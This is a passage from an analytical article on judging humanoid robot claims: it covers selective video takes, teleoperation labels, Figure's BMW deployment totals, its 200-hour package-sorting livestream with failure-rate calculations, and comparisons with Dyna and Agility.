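Adcock's clip shows one success, and viewers don't know how many attempts Figure made. If a robot succeeds in a fraction *p* of its attempts and the attempts are independent, it fails all of *k* attempts with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A robot that succeeds one time in five has an 89% chance of producing a usable video in ten attempts.

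| Success rate per attempt | Chance of a good take in 10 attempts | Attempts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 5 |
| 20% | 89% | 14 |
| 5% | 40% | 59 |
| 1% | 10% | 299 |

A crew can film many attempts at a short task in little time. If each take lasted 41 seconds and resetting the scene took two minutes, they could film 22 takes an hour. In two hours, a robot that succeeded only one time in 20 would have a 90% chance of producing a good take. Nothing suggests that Figure needed so many attempts, and Figure 03 may have succeeded on its first try, but a viewer can't tell from the video how many there were.

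A video of a robot succeeding is weak evidence of reliability if the company chose it from many takes. Suppose a viewer thinks a robot is equally likely to have a success rate of 90% or 20%. If the company films ten takes and posts a successful one, the better robot is almost certain to produce a video, but the worse one also has an 89% chance. The video should therefore raise the viewer's confidence that the robot is the better one from 50% to only 53%. If the company instead announces a single attempt in advance and the robot succeeds, that confidence should rise to 82%, even though the footage might be identical.

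The formula is approximate because real attempts are rarely independent. If glare from a window ruins every take, more takes help less than the formula implies. Engineers may also adjust the robot or rearrange the room after each failure, giving later takes a better chance. Just Tech's *Behind the Curtain*, based on fieldwork among people who build and operate such machines, describes months of failed attempts behind a single successful second of film. A project like that may involve real improvement as well as selection, and viewers would need the record of attempts to separate the two.

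### What editing hides and which labels help

Choosing the best takes can improve a video far more when the video has cuts. If a robot completes each of a chore's five steps 20% of the time, it would complete the whole chore in about one run out of 3,000, and ten uncut runs would have a 0.3% chance of including a complete one. If the crew could film each step separately, ten takes of each would give them a 57% chance of having all five, for about the same amount of filming. The edited video would seem to show a robot that can do the whole chore, although the robot would almost never complete it in a single run.

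A cut can also hide a person putting a dropped object back, a change of battery or a switch to another robot. When a video is played at four times normal speed, a robot that takes four minutes to clear a plate seems to take one. Tight framing hides the people and equipment around the robot. Just Tech describes a competition where a humanoid crossed the finish line of an obstacle course with four engineers around it. Two held a frame to catch it if it fell, and two steered it by keyboard and remote control. A close-up of the robot's upper body could have left out all four.

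In an extreme case, a 2026 promotional video by Qualia, a small robotics software company, appeared to show a humanoid washing dishes in a kitchen. The company's founder later admitted that the humanoid was "not a real robot".

Each of these faults needs its own disclosure:

| Fault | Disclosure that repairs it | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best take | The number of attempts, including practice takes | A loose definition of success |
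| Cuts | One continuous shot | The shot may be the best of many |
| Speeded-up playback | A speed label, or a clock in view | Time spent on preparation |
| Tight framing | A wide shot and a statement of who controlled the robot | An operator in another room |

Labels became more common after the shirt-folding video. Gizmodo found three companies that added them in spring 2024. Astribot, a Chinese maker, put "no teleoperation" in the corner of its video, and the Canadian company Sanctuary AI labelled its robot "autonomous". Adcock gave the most detail, stating that a Figure video used neural networks throughout, with no teleoperation, and that the company had filmed it continuously at normal speed. He did not give the number of attempts.

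The label "no teleoperation" rules out a person steering the robot, but the robot could still be replaying a fixed sequence of movements that works only if every object is in its planned place. The label "autonomous" doesn't rule this out either, since a robot replaying such a sequence is also acting without a person's control. A company can exclude a fixed sequence by letting someone move the objects just before or during the task. This made the apple clip more informative than an ordinary video of a robot picking up an apple.

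Many companies still post videos without stating whether a person was controlling the robot. On 28 October 2026 Token Runner checked ten videos from six makers, along with the companies' own pages about them. Three, all from Figure, came with a statement that the robot was autonomous. One from AGIBOT was partly labelled, and five from Unitree, Boston Dynamics and UBTech had no statement. The site could not check the tenth, from 1X. None of the videos disclosed when a person was steering. The sample is small and Token Runner is little known, but its count fits companies' incentives, since they gain from announcing that a robot worked alone but not from announcing that it had help.

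In *A skeptic's guide to evaluating viral humanoid robot videos*, Hsu relays advice from Dipam Patel, a doctoral researcher at Purdue University, that viewers should assume a person is controlling the robot remotely unless a company or research paper explicitly states otherwise. This rule works best for videos of robots handling objects, because acrobatics are more likely to be rehearsed routines than the work of an operator. It can also be unfair to a company that merely left out a label. Unitree, for example, labels some of its videos "Fully Autonomous" but not others. The rule is still a sensible default, because a company with an autonomous robot can say so in a few words.

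Those labels are still the company's own claims, and viewers can't tell whether a label is true just by reading it. A careful viewer can check whether footage is continuous and how fast it is playing by watching a clock or a person walking past. Footage doesn't reveal how many attempts the robot made or whether someone was operating it remotely, so confirming those claims takes an outsider in the room or access to the robot's logs. Figure labels its videos more fully than most of its competitors, but nobody has independently tested any of its home demonstrations, according to Modern Robotics.

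## A factory deployment: Figure's robots at BMW

A car maker that uses humanoid robots in its plant can see what a video leaves out, including failed attempts, idle robots and the people standing nearby. Figure's work at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, is unusually well documented. Both companies have described it several times since 2024, and BMW's spokespeople have answered reporters' questions about Figure's claims.

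### From practice to live production

Figure announced a commercial agreement with BMW in January 2024, but neither company disclosed the price or length. Later that year, a Figure 02, Figure's second-generation humanoid, spent several weeks at a BMW plant putting sheet-metal parts into fixtures. In August 2024, BMW Group called the trial successful but said that no Figure robots were then at the plant and that it had no definite timetable for bringing any in.

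In February 2025 Adcock wrote on LinkedIn that Figure had "a fleet of robots performing end-to-end operations". When Fortune asked BMW what this involved, BMW spokesperson Steve Wilson said that only one Figure robot worked at the plant at a time, picking up and placing parts outside production hours. He would not say whether BMW had a single robot or several taking turns.

Most readers would take Adcock's words to mean that several robots were running a stretch of BMW's production, but Figure's robot was not yet doing any production work. His wording can still be defended, because two robots taking turns might pass for a fleet, and "end-to-end" could describe one task from start to finish. In early March, Adcock told a conference that the robots were running every day at BMW's largest plant, which could also have been true of practice sessions.

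The robot moved into live production sometime in March. At the end of the month Adcock posted a video with the comment "This isn't a test". The video shows one robot carrying metal parts from a shelf to a welding cell while a second stands idle. BMW told *Fortune* that a single robot was doing the same limited job it had practised, and would not explain the second one. *390亿美元，全球具身智能顶流Figure的三重泡沫* (周, 2026), which summarises a *Forbes* profile of Adcock, reports that the pilot had another robot on site to take over during charging.

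### The job and its targets

*F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, Figure's closing report from November 2025, describes a job normally done by an employee, who takes sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and places them on a welding fixture, which holds them in position. Conventional industrial robots then weld the parts and feed them into the main line. Figure 02 took over the loading, with three parts in each cycle. The difficulty was placing parts within a 5-millimetre tolerance in two seconds.

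The robot handled the same kind of part at the same station throughout, so the deployment tested reliability much more than generalization. Figure defined three measures for it:

| Measure | Target | What the target implies over 30,000 cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle time | 84 seconds, including 37 seconds of loading | 700 hours of work |
| Placement accuracy: share of cycles with all three parts loaded correctly | Above 99% per shift | Fewer than 300 faulty cycles |
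| Interventions: times a person had to pause or reset the robot | Zero per shift | None |

These are good measures, and they address several questions that demonstration videos leave open. But Figure published only the targets, and Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025) noted at the time that the company had shared no data on how well the robots met them.

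Figure almost certainly has the results. Its report refers to "every intervention logged", which implies that Figure counted interventions and that there was at least one. The success rate would also be unusually precise. If the robot loaded 99% of 30,000 cycles correctly and the cycles were independent, the margin of error would be about a tenth of a percentage point, whereas many laboratory tests of robots rely on ten trials. Figure would have had good reason to publish the results if it had met all three targets, so their absence suggests that it missed at least one, although BMW may have wanted to keep details of its production line private.

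Other makers have disclosed less flattering numbers. According to Techstrong, an executive at the Chinese company UBTech acknowledged that its humanoids produce only about 30% to 50% as much as human workers on selected tasks. That comparison is more useful than a large total to a factory manager deciding whether to buy a robot.

### What the totals imply

Figure reported that its robots loaded more than 90,000 parts, ran for more than 1,250 hours and contributed to more than 30,000 BMW X3 cars. At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts take 30,000 cycles, or one per car. The part and car totals are therefore probably the same count stated in two ways.

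Completing 30,000 cycles in 1,250 hours means an average of 150 seconds per cycle, nearly 1.8 times the 84-second target. If "90,000+" means fewer than 100,000 parts and "1,250+" means fewer than 1,300 hours, the average is still between about 135 and 156 seconds.

Figure did not define runtime, so this average is not a measured cycle time. The robot could not load parts until the fixture's door opened, so it had to wait for the welding robots and through any stoppage on the line. BMW had also planned to begin live production with short intervals of loading, and Figure may have included hours of practice in the total. If the robot took exactly 84 seconds for every cycle, it spent 700 hours working and the other 550 waiting. The published totals are also compatible with a robot that worked more slowly, or that often stopped until someone reset it.

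Figure describes an 11-month deployment with ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday. Eleven months of such shifts would total roughly 2,400 hours, about twice the reported runtime of 1,250 hours. That runtime would fill 125 shifts, or 25 working weeks, which fits Figure's mention elsewhere in the report of "six months of daily runtime". Figure probably spent the other months on testing and a gradual start, unless it counted only part of each shift.

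On that reading, the robot averaged 240 cycles a shift, compared with about 430 for a station running without pause at the target speed. Figure also estimates that the robot took 1.2 million steps and walked more than 200 miles. That works out at 40 short steps and about 11 metres per cycle, walking between the rack and the fixture.

The claim that the robot "contributed to the production of 30,000 cars" is accurate, but it sounds like much more than loading three parts per car. The number depends on how many cars pass the station, so it would have been just as large if the robot had loaded only one part per car. It also doesn't show that BMW depended on the robot, since an employee could have loaded the same parts.

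The parts and hours are better evidence of capability. They show that Figure 02 could repeat a useful job over months of factory shifts, which a race or short video can't show. Outsiders still don't know how much help it needed, or whether it needed less by the end. A monthly count of interventions would have shown both, along with the rate of progress on one fixed task.

Figure reports "minimal hardware failures" without giving a number, but it does name the forearm as the part that failed most often. The forearm has to fit three directions of movement into a tight space that is hard to cool. In Figure 02, it also held a circuit board that passed signals between the main computer and the wrist motors. For the next model, Figure 03, engineers removed the board and the moving cables and connected each wrist's motor controller directly to the main computer.

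This disclosure is credible because a company gains little by naming its least reliable part. It is also an example of a deployment improving a product, although outsiders would need failure rates for both models to measure the improvement. Figure no longer maintains the older robots. 虎嗅网's *想改造工厂的机器人，先被工厂改造了* (2026) reports that the company sent most of them to a furnace in Finland and kept a few at its headquarters.

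### What BMW confirmed

In early 2026 BMW Group confirmed Figure's totals of 90,000 components, 30,000 cars and roughly 1,250 hours in its own press release, along with the ten-hour weekday shifts. BMW described the work as a pilot project and said that the robot had worked safely and that moving from the laboratory to the factory had taken less time than expected.

BMW's confirmation makes it very unlikely that Figure invented the deployment or greatly exaggerated its volume. BMW can count its own cars and would notice if the parts had not reached the fixture. But it probably did not measure everything in its release itself, since the count of 1.2 million steps almost certainly came from Figure's robots. BMW wrote that the results demonstrated "measurable added value", but it published no measurement of that value and gave no success rate, cycle time or number of interventions.

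BMW also has a reason to present the project favourably, because it wants to be known as a technology leader. Its spokespeople have been more informative than its announcements. Wilson corrected the impression of a working fleet when he answered questions from *Fortune*, and BMW later did the same for Figure 03 in its answers to *Forbes*. A customer's confirmation is therefore stronger evidence when a reporter has asked how many robots were working and whether the factory was using what they produced.

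### Figure 03 and the June 2026 video

Figure 03 came to Spartanburg in June 2026 for a more varied job, which car makers call sequencing. As BMW Group (2026) describes it, parts arrive unsorted in large containers, and the robot picks them out and places them in a trolley in the order the assembly line needs them. An automated vehicle then takes the trolley from a collection point to the assembly workers.

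Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* explains that a fixed series of movements would not be enough because parts shift, rotate and cover one another. The robot has to look at each arrangement and correct its movements as it goes. It also has to coordinate its hands and feet to pull a heavy cart. Sequencing therefore requires more adaptability than loading a fixture, but Figure gave no speed, success rate or number of parts.

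Figure called the work a "first demonstration", while BMW announced that Figure 03 "will now start at Spartanburg" and looked forward to "deploying" it. Some readers took this to mean regular production work. 李's *Figure 03上岗！宝马扩大部署人形机器人，承担更多高强度生产作业* presents the work as a formal deployment and a step towards large-scale industrial use. It quotes a JPMorgan analyst who had visited the plant and thought the robots were already actively involved in its logistics.

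BMW was more cautious about its plans. In *Figuring out humanoid logistics at Spartanburg*, a spokesperson told the trade magazine Automotive Logistics that the company aimed to validate the application and gain experience, and gave no target for the number of robots. Figure 03 could work for four to five hours before another robot had to take over while it charged, so staffing one position continuously would take more than one robot, which affects the cost.

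Figure released a promotional video in June that shows four robots. According to 周's summary of an October *Forbes* report, BMW told the magazine that only one of them did the work. Figure had also sent five to ten employees to make sure the filming went smoothly.

The staff may have been moving carts, watching for safety problems or running cameras, so their presence doesn't mean that anyone was controlling the robot. But a viewer who saw four robots and no attendants would have greatly overestimated how much work the robots could do for each person supporting them. The filming involved one working robot and at least five staff, so it isn't evidence of whether Figure 03 could save labour.

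The two companies also disagreed about the size and status of the project. Adcock told *Forbes* that six to eight Figure robots were at the plant and that he was fairly sure BMW was paying for them. BMW described a test outside production with two or three robots, and said the test had ended and no Figure robots were operating there. Adcock may have been thinking of an earlier date, or counting spares. The video shows four robots, more than BMW counted, so at least one may have come only for the filming.

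BMW's account shows that the analyst's visit was a weaker check than it seemed, because a visitor can watch a robot sort parts without knowing whether the assembly line will use them. BMW's June announcement had encouraged the belief that it would, since it described how parts would reach assembly workers without explaining that the test was not part of production.

Figure 02 went from a trial of several weeks in 2024 to months of shifts on a similar task in 2025, which is a gain in endurance. Figure 03 then tried a harder task for a shorter time. Without success rates for either robot, outsiders cannot tell how much better the newer one is. Modern Robotics notes that Figure has published few deployment numbers in general.

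Workers can sometimes provide a further check. Investors and commentators have suggested that the delivery company UPS is another Figure customer. According to 周, a spokesperson for the UPS drivers' union said the company had not notified it of any Figure tests, although UPS must give advance notice of tests that could affect employees. The lack of notice is a reason to doubt that the robots are doing UPS's regular work, though it doesn't rule out an agreement or a test elsewhere.

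### BMW's plans in Europe

BMW has continued to test humanoids with a different supplier, the Swiss-based Hexagon Robotics. Its plant in Leipzig, Germany, is trying Hexagon's AEON robot for assembling high-voltage batteries and making components. In an early 2026 release, BMW said a robot must pass an assessment on paper, laboratory tests on real BMW tasks, a first test in a plant and then a pilot. AEON had its first plant test in December 2025, and BMW scheduled another from April 2026 and the pilot for that summer. BMWBlog reports that BMW wants two of the robots in full production by the end of 2026.

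In BMW's scheme, even the 2025 "deployment" at Spartanburg was a pilot, a stage that comes before any decision to use robots routinely. BMW's choice of Hexagon does not necessarily mean it judged Figure poorly, since Hexagon was already a long-standing supplier of sensors and software. In October BMW told *Forbes* only that it and Figure were still evaluating humanoids and exchanging experience.

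AEON also moves on wheels. 虎嗅网 reports that the Chinese company Galbot chose wheels for its commercial robots because customers mainly needed them to move, grasp and place things, and legs were noisy and shortened battery life. A factory may therefore buy a humanoid because its arms and software are useful, and the purchase may be weak evidence of how well humanoids walk.

### Digit at GXO

Agility Robotics has a comparable record in warehousing. The company reports that its humanoid, Digit, has moved more than 100,000 totes (reusable boxes for carrying goods) at a site run by logistics company GXO. Digit takes each tote from a mobile robot and puts it on a conveyor. Techstrong reports that GXO pays for this as a service and describes it as a multi-year commercial deployment rather than another proof of concept.

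GXO describes a multi-year paid arrangement for Digit, which is stronger evidence of commercial use than anything BMW has confirmed about Figure. This suggests that GXO expects the robot to remain useful after the publicity fades. It doesn't prove that Digit costs less than a human worker, because a customer may pay to gain experience with a new technology or may get a favourable price.

Agility supplied the number of totes, and GXO confirmed only the kind of contract. The total is also harder to interpret than Figure's because it comes without operating hours, so it gives almost no indication of Digit's speed. At one tote a minute, 100,000 totes would take about 1,670 hours, or 167 ten-hour shifts, and at one every three minutes they would take 5,000 hours, or 500 shifts.

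Techstrong finds that neither Figure and BMW nor Agility and GXO have published enough about human interventions, uptime and maintenance costs to show how independently the robots work, or how their cost compares with that of other ways of doing the job. Customers are well placed to fill these gaps. GXO, for example, could report each quarter how many totes Digit moves in an hour on the same conveyor and how often an employee has to help.

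## A long unattended run: Figure's 200-hour package-sorting livestream

In May 2026, Figure livestreamed its robots sorting packages for 200 hours, which let anyone watch for the failures that factory reports leave out.

### From eight hours to 200

The run began as a response to Scott Walter, who co-founded the simulation company Deneb Robotics in 1985. Walter had argued that humanoids would have "limited utility" until they could match human speed and work an eight-hour shift without intervention. According to RoboHorizon's *Figure CEO Claims 8-Hour Autonomous Shifts, Vows Livestream to Prove It* (2026), Adcock replied that Figure's robots already did this every day. When pressed for proof, he promised a livestream for the next day.

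The stream started on 13 May. A Figure 03 robot stood at a conveyor, found the barcode on each package and placed the package with the barcode facing the belt, so a scanner could read it from below. Other robots waited on wireless chargers. A battery lasts about four hours, and when a robot was running low, it signalled for another to take its place and walked off to charge.

Figure kept the robots running after eight hours passed without anything it regarded as a failure. After about 50 hours, it aimed to run them until one failed, according to Traders Union's *Brett Adcock*. OODA Loop's *Figure AI's humanoid robots sort 88,000 packages in 72 hours* also describes a mechanical breakdown as the planned end. Figure instead stopped on 22 May, as The Asia Business Daily's *Three Shifts of Eight Hours, No Food or Sleep for 200 Hours* reports, without announcing a breakdown. The final count was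 249,560 packages, according to heise online's *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment*.

One outlet gave the total as 149,000 packages, which is almost certainly a misprint. The count had reached 101,391 after 81 hours, according to The Machine Herald's *Figure AI Streams a Fleet of Humanoids Sorting Packages*. At that pace, one package every 2.9 seconds, the robots would reach about 250,000 by hour 200. A total of 149,000 would mean they had slowed to nine seconds per package for the rest of the run.

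The robots were at Figure's headquarters, although some coverage placed them in a working warehouse. Figure therefore chose the packages, the belt and the lighting, and no customer was waiting for the parcels. Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream* locates the headquarters in San Jose, while The Machine Herald locates it in nearby Sunnyvale.

### Ten hours against an intern

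Partway through the run, Figure matched the robots against an intern named Aime in a ten-hour contest. Aime won by 12,924 packages to 12,732, a difference of about nine minutes of work.

Adcock reported averages of 2.79 seconds per package for Aime and 2.83 for the robots. Both averages divide the full ten hours by the number of packages sorted, so Aime's includes the meal and rest breaks that California law required. If those breaks totaled an hour, Aime averaged about 2.5 seconds while sorting. The robots had no breaks because they worked in relay. ForkLog's *Figure AI's Robots Defeated by Human in Parcel Sorting Contest* (2026) describes one robot replacing another after about an hour, and another change more than three hours later.

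The contest supports Figure's claim that its robots sort at roughly human speed over a shift. But it included only one human sorter, an intern, and a warehouse could not ask staff to keep up Aime's pace every day. ProPakistani (2026) reports blisters and a left forearm that Aime said felt broken. Adcock predicted that no human would ever win again. The scores he posted measured speed but not the share of barcodes each side placed correctly, so they don't show who did the job better.

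### What counted as a failure

Adcock's early posts claimed "zero failures", but later coverage was narrower. Human Progress, quoting Interesting Engineering, describes a run without "a single hardware failure". The difference matters because viewers saw many things go wrong.

Adcock had said that the robots would sometimes get stuck or meet a situation too unlike their training, and that the Helix software would then reset them automatically. A robot with a hardware or software fault would walk away for maintenance and another would take over, as Glitchwire (2026) reports. The Asia Business Daily's *Will Parcel Sorting Part-Time Jobs Disappear?* describes robots pausing when boxes were stacked or misaligned, and one that seemed to freeze and needed a reset to continue. Ayanna Howard, a roboticist and dean of engineering at Ohio State University, pointed to packages placed with the barcode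 facing the wrong way and to one that a robot knocked off the conveyor.

| Event | Did Figure count it as a failure? | Number reported |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware breakdown | Yes | Zero |
| Automatic reset | No | None given |
| Robot leaving to charge | No | None given |
| Robot leaving for maintenance | Apparently not | None given |
| Dropped or wrongly placed package | No | No confirmed rate |

Maintenance is the hardest of these to interpret, because a robot could have broken down and left without ending the run. Early coverage names the robots Bob, Frank and Gary. *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo* (Jungco, 2026) mentions a fourth, Rose, and heise online names Bob, Jim and Rose. If each name belonged to one robot, at least five took part. Figure may simply have rotated them, but outsiders can't tell whether any left with a fault.

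Running for 200 hours without a stoppage of the whole line is still informative. The robots averaged 2.88 seconds per package, including every reset and change of robot. At the contest's pace of 2.83 seconds, they would have needed 196 hours to sort the same number. Stoppages can therefore have added only about four hours beyond those already reflected in the contest's pace. This fits Adcock's statement, in an interview about 50 hours into the run, that there had been "almost no downtime".

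Label accuracy is much less certain. In the same interview, published in The Star's *Robotics CEO vows no intervention in humanoids’ viral trial run* (2026), Adcock gave a goal of 90% success in flipping packages for barcode scanning, which implies that the robots had not yet reached it. If the measure covered every package, at least 25,000 of the 250,000 would have gone down the belt wrongly. It may cover only packages that the robot has to turn over, a smaller and harder group. The Machine Herald also mentions a breakage rate of 0.3% from another outlet, or about 750 packages, but found no confirmation of it.

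If the camera shows the labels clearly, viewers could estimate the error rate themselves. Checking 1,000 packages would take 48 minutes of footage, at 2.88 seconds each, and would give the error rate to within about two percentage points.

### The suspicion of remote control

Many viewers suspected that a person was remotely controlling the robots. One robot seemed to touch its head, which some took for an operator adjusting a headset. Viewers had interpreted the fall of Tesla's Optimus in Miami in a similar way. Adcock told Bloomberg Television that there was "absolutely no teleoperation" and that the software ran on the robots themselves. He said that a robot lifts its left hand out of the way whenever it turns left for packages.

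That explanation can be checked by seeing whether the gesture recurs at every turn, which would look more like a policy than a human operator. Even an oddly human gesture would be weak evidence of an operator, because Figure trained its earlier package-sorting policies on recordings of people controlling the robots, and the robots may have picked up those people's habits.

Nield was unconvinced by the headset theory in TechRadar's *Figure AI streamed humanoid robots sorting packages for 8 hours straight*. Contrary to Nield's article, Figure does have a reason to lie, because it raises money on the strength of its robots' autonomy. A better argument for believing Figure is that its public denial was specific and covered 200 hours of footage, so a single former employee or leaked log could disprove it. Jungco points out that the results come from Figure's own stream, not an independent audit.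 No outsider has reported inspecting the control logs, so the claim of full autonomy is plausible but unconfirmed.

### What 200 clean hours imply

A run without failures puts an upper limit on the likely failure rate. If failures occur at random and at a constant rate, with an average of *M* hours between them, the chance of running for *T* hours without one is e^(−*T*/*M*). The 95% lower bound on *M* is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is *T* divided by the natural logarithm of 20, or almost exactly *T*/3. This is the counterpart in hours of the 3/*n* rule for trials.

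| Hours without a failure | 95% lower bound on mean time between failures |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 2.7 hours |
| 24 | 8 hours |
| 200 | 67 hours |

The eight-hour shift that Walter asked for would have been a weak test, because robots that failed once every eight hours on average would have passed it 37% of the time. Extending the run to 200 hours practically rules out robots that bad, so what began as a publicity stunt became useful evidence.

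A lower bound of 67 hours between failures is still modest for a business. A warehouse with 100 such stations, each failing once every 67 hours on average, would have about three failures every two hours. The true average may be far higher, but demonstrating an average of 1,000 hours would take about 3,000 hours without a failure, or 125 days of continuous work at one station.

The calculation rests on three assumptions. One is a constant failure rate, which is doubtful for machines with motors and joints that wear out. Several robots shared the 200 hours, and if five split them equally, each worked only 40. The run is therefore little evidence of how a robot performs in its thousandth hour. The 1,250 hours that Figure reported at BMW are more relevant to wear, even without a failure count.

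The textbook version also assumes that the testers fix the length of the run beforehand, whereas Figure changed its plan repeatedly. This matters less than it might seem, because the bound is too high only if the robots last more than three times their true average time to failure, and the chance of that is 5% however often Figure extends the run. Restarting the clock after a failed attempt would make the bound unreliable, but Figure would have found that hard to conceal in a stream with millions of viewers. The bound would also be unreliable if Figure stopped because engineers saw a fault coming. Nothing suggests that it did, but the company ended the run without the failure it had been waiting for, so outsiders can't rule that out.

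The most doubtful assumption in interpreting the run is that "failure" has one fixed meaning. The bound of 67 hours applies only to the breakdowns that Figure counted. If resets also counted as failures, a robot that reset itself once an hour would average one hour between failures, even if its hardware never broke down. A warehouse manager might tolerate resets that last a few seconds, but would want to know how many there were.

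### A quarter of a million similar picks

Jesse Coors-Blankenship, an investor who spoke to Business Insider, said the conveyor was a large loop that kept bringing back the same packages. He saw the stream as a test of reliability, not of the throughput a busy warehouse would need. Figure has not disclosed how many packages were on the loop, but if there were 500, the robots handled each one about 500 times.

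Repetition tests endurance well because it exposes overheating, loose cables, software that slows down as memory fills up, and rare combinations of awkward packages. A policy that got stuck once in 10,000 picks would have got stuck about 25 times during the run, and the robots would have needed a way to recover each time. Figure's failure count does not include automatic recoveries, although recovering without help is a real skill.

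The number of different packages matters more than the number of picks when judging how well a robot handles new packages. A 250,000th pick from the same loop adds almost nothing to what the first few thousand showed about unfamiliar parcels. The run provides only one sample for a claim about new tasks, because it covered a single task. Mistakes also had little consequence, since a wrongly placed package would come round the loop again instead of going to the wrong city.

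Howard called the run impressive for its length but thought the robots still looked more like a "science project" than machines ready for real logistics. They were doing one small part of package sorting, and a logistics centre also needs robots or people to deal with damaged labels, jams and oversized parcels. Jonathan Hurst of Agility, a competitor, was less generous. "Congratulations. We did that two years ago," he said, referring to Digit's work for customers including Amazon and GXO. Agility's customer sites are better evidence of demand than of uninterrupted running. But unlike Digit's work, Figure's stream did not serve a customer who needed the packages sorted.

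### Fifteen months on one task

Figure has published results on package sorting since early 2025, so package sorting is one of the few humanoid tasks with measurements at three dates. Figure's *Helix Accelerating Real-World Logistics*, from February 2025, gave speed only relative to the people who had demonstrated the task. Its *Scaling Helix*, from June 2025, gave absolute numbers for both February and June.

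| | February 2025 | June 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per package | About 5.0 | 4.31 or 4.05, depending on the model | 2.88 |
| Barcodes correctly placed | About 70% | 94.4% or above 92%, respectively | Not published |
| Length of published run | Not given | 1 hour | 200 hours |

In the summary of its June report, Figure claims 4.05 seconds per package and about 95% label accuracy, but these results come from two different models, and the report doesn't show either one achieving both. One model took 4.31 seconds per package and placed 94.4% of barcodes correctly. A version with a larger network took 4.05 seconds, and Figure gave its accuracy only as above 92%.

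For the faster model, output rose from 720 packages an hour in February 2025 to 889 in June and about 1,250 in May 2026. Output grew 23% in a little over three months, then 40% in the next eleven, so compound growth fell from about 6% a month to about 3%. These figures suggest steady improvement in speed, with no sign of acceleration.

Even this comparison is rough. It probably understates the early gain, because the February packages were simpler, while by June the robot was also handling soft plastic bags and flat envelopes. The 2026 average comes from a continuous run that included resets and changes of robot, which would understate the later gain, but the packages on the loop may have been easier than those in Figure's 2025 tests. Figure had also replaced the robot by the 2026 run, and nobody can separate the effects of the new hardware and the new software.

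The robots' speed also depends partly on a software setting. In the February report, Figure described "Sport Mode", which compresses the policy's short sequences of movement commands into less time, so that the robot makes the same movements faster. This required no further training and worked for speed increases of up to 50%. Beyond that, the movements became too imprecise and the robot needed frequent resets. A company can therefore trade accuracy for speed, and without the label accuracy for May 2026, outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from greater skill. If accuracy had fallen from 94% to 85%, the robots would still have placed more barcodes correctly per hour than in 2025, but they would also have made well over three times as many mistakes per hour.

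Figure has included time spent on resets in a published throughput measure at least once, in its February report.

Run length grew the most, from a 60-minute video that Figure posted in June 2025 to 200 hours, but it is the worst of the three measures of progress because the company decides how long to film. The earlier robot may have been able to work for a day, since an hour without failures shows only that it probably averaged more than 20 minutes between failures. The 200-hour run is much stronger evidence of endurance, but comparing the two runs doesn't show how much endurance improved.

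The June report also contains a better-controlled comparison, in which Figure changed only the amount of recorded demonstrations used to train the network. With 10 hours of recordings, the robot took 6.84 seconds per package and placed 88.2% of barcodes correctly. With 60 hours, it took 4.31 seconds and placed 94.4% correctly, so the extra data cut handling time by 37% and roughly halved the errors. This is clearer evidence of what drives improvement than the comparison between years, although Figure did not report how many packages each test included.

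### Napkins without legs

A year before Figure's run, Dyna Robotics, a Californian start-up, reported that its DYNA-1 policy had folded cloth napkins unattended for 24 hours, using a pair of stationary arms rather than a humanoid. *A Robot Learns How to Fold Napkins* (Pierce, 2025) describes how the arms picked up one napkin at a time, made four folds and put it in a bin. Dyna reported a success rate above 99.4%, with no human intervention, at 60% of human speed.

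SiliconANGLE (2025) notes that Dyna's test was internal, so it was no better checked than Figure's, and it had no public stream. Reported totals also differ, from more than 700 napkins (Robotics & Automation News, 2025) to more than 850 (Pierce). These totals imply about 100 to 125 seconds per napkin. If that was 60% of human speed, a person would need more than a minute to fold one, which seems slow. Dyna may have measured speed only while the arms were folding.

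Dyna published a success rate, which Figure did not. Dyna's rate of 99.4% means that its robot failed on about four or five napkins, and a restaurant can work out what those failures would cost. Figure's robots handled about 300 times as many objects in 200 hours, but a warehouse couldn't work out the cost of their failures from the published results.

The comparison also raises the question of what the human shape contributed. Fixed arms don't have to balance and can run on wall power, so Dyna's machine doesn't need the swaps between robots that Figure carried out smoothly. The ability to walk to a different job when the packages ran out could justify the extra difficulty of using a humanoid, but Figure's robots did only one job for the whole 200 hours. Dyna's arms now work in hotels and laundries for up to 16 hours a day, according to heise online.

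Dyna's later results show that a high success rate on familiar work can be a poor guide to performance elsewhere. In a 2026 press release carried by The Winchester Sun, the company compared DYNA-1 with its successor, DYNA-2. Both completed 99.9% of tasks in real-world evaluations, but DYNA-2's work met customers' quality standards 1.55 times as often. When Dyna took the models to a new customer without training them for the site, 87% of DYNA-2's work passed the quality check, compared with only 46% of DYNA-1's.

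## A new model release: Helix 2.5 in thirty unfamiliar homes

Dyna's comparison of its two models covered one new customer. In September 2026, Figure sent robots running its new model, Helix 2.5, into 30 unfamiliar homes. It published the number of failures, which it had not done for its work at BMW.

In a model release, a company announces a new policy, or several policies that share the same initial training. The company usually describes the network and its training data and posts videos of robots running the network. Some companies also include test results. A release can change what a robot does without any new hardware.

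Each company picks its own version numbers, and they aren't tied to any measure of ability, so you can't tell from them which company's robots improved most. Figure went from Helix in February 2025 to Helix 02 in January 2026 and Helix 2.5 in September. Physical Intelligence took a year to go from π0.5 to π0.7, while Google DeepMind went from Gemini Robotics 2 to 2.5 in just over three months.

A version name may cover more than one policy. Figure used the name Helix 02 for the dishwasher demonstration described below, the 200-hour sorting run, and two tidying videos. *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy* shows a robot sidestepping between a couch and a coffee table as it tidies, and *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy* shows two robots resetting a bedroom in under two minutes. Helix 2.5 also tidies living rooms and makes beds, but it does so in unfamiliar homes. Someone who compared the earlier videos with the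 ones from September might miss that difference and see no progress.

### Helix 02 and the dishwasher

The original Helix controlled only a robot's upper body. According to Figure, Helix 02 controls the whole robot through three layers that work at different speeds. The slowest, System 2, interprets the scene and an instruction such as "Walk to the dishwasher and open it", then passes a goal to System 1. System 1, the camera-guided network, turns that goal into a target for every joint, and System 0, the balance network, moves the joints to those targets. System 2 can therefore set a goal such as getting a bowl from the counter without planning any footsteps.

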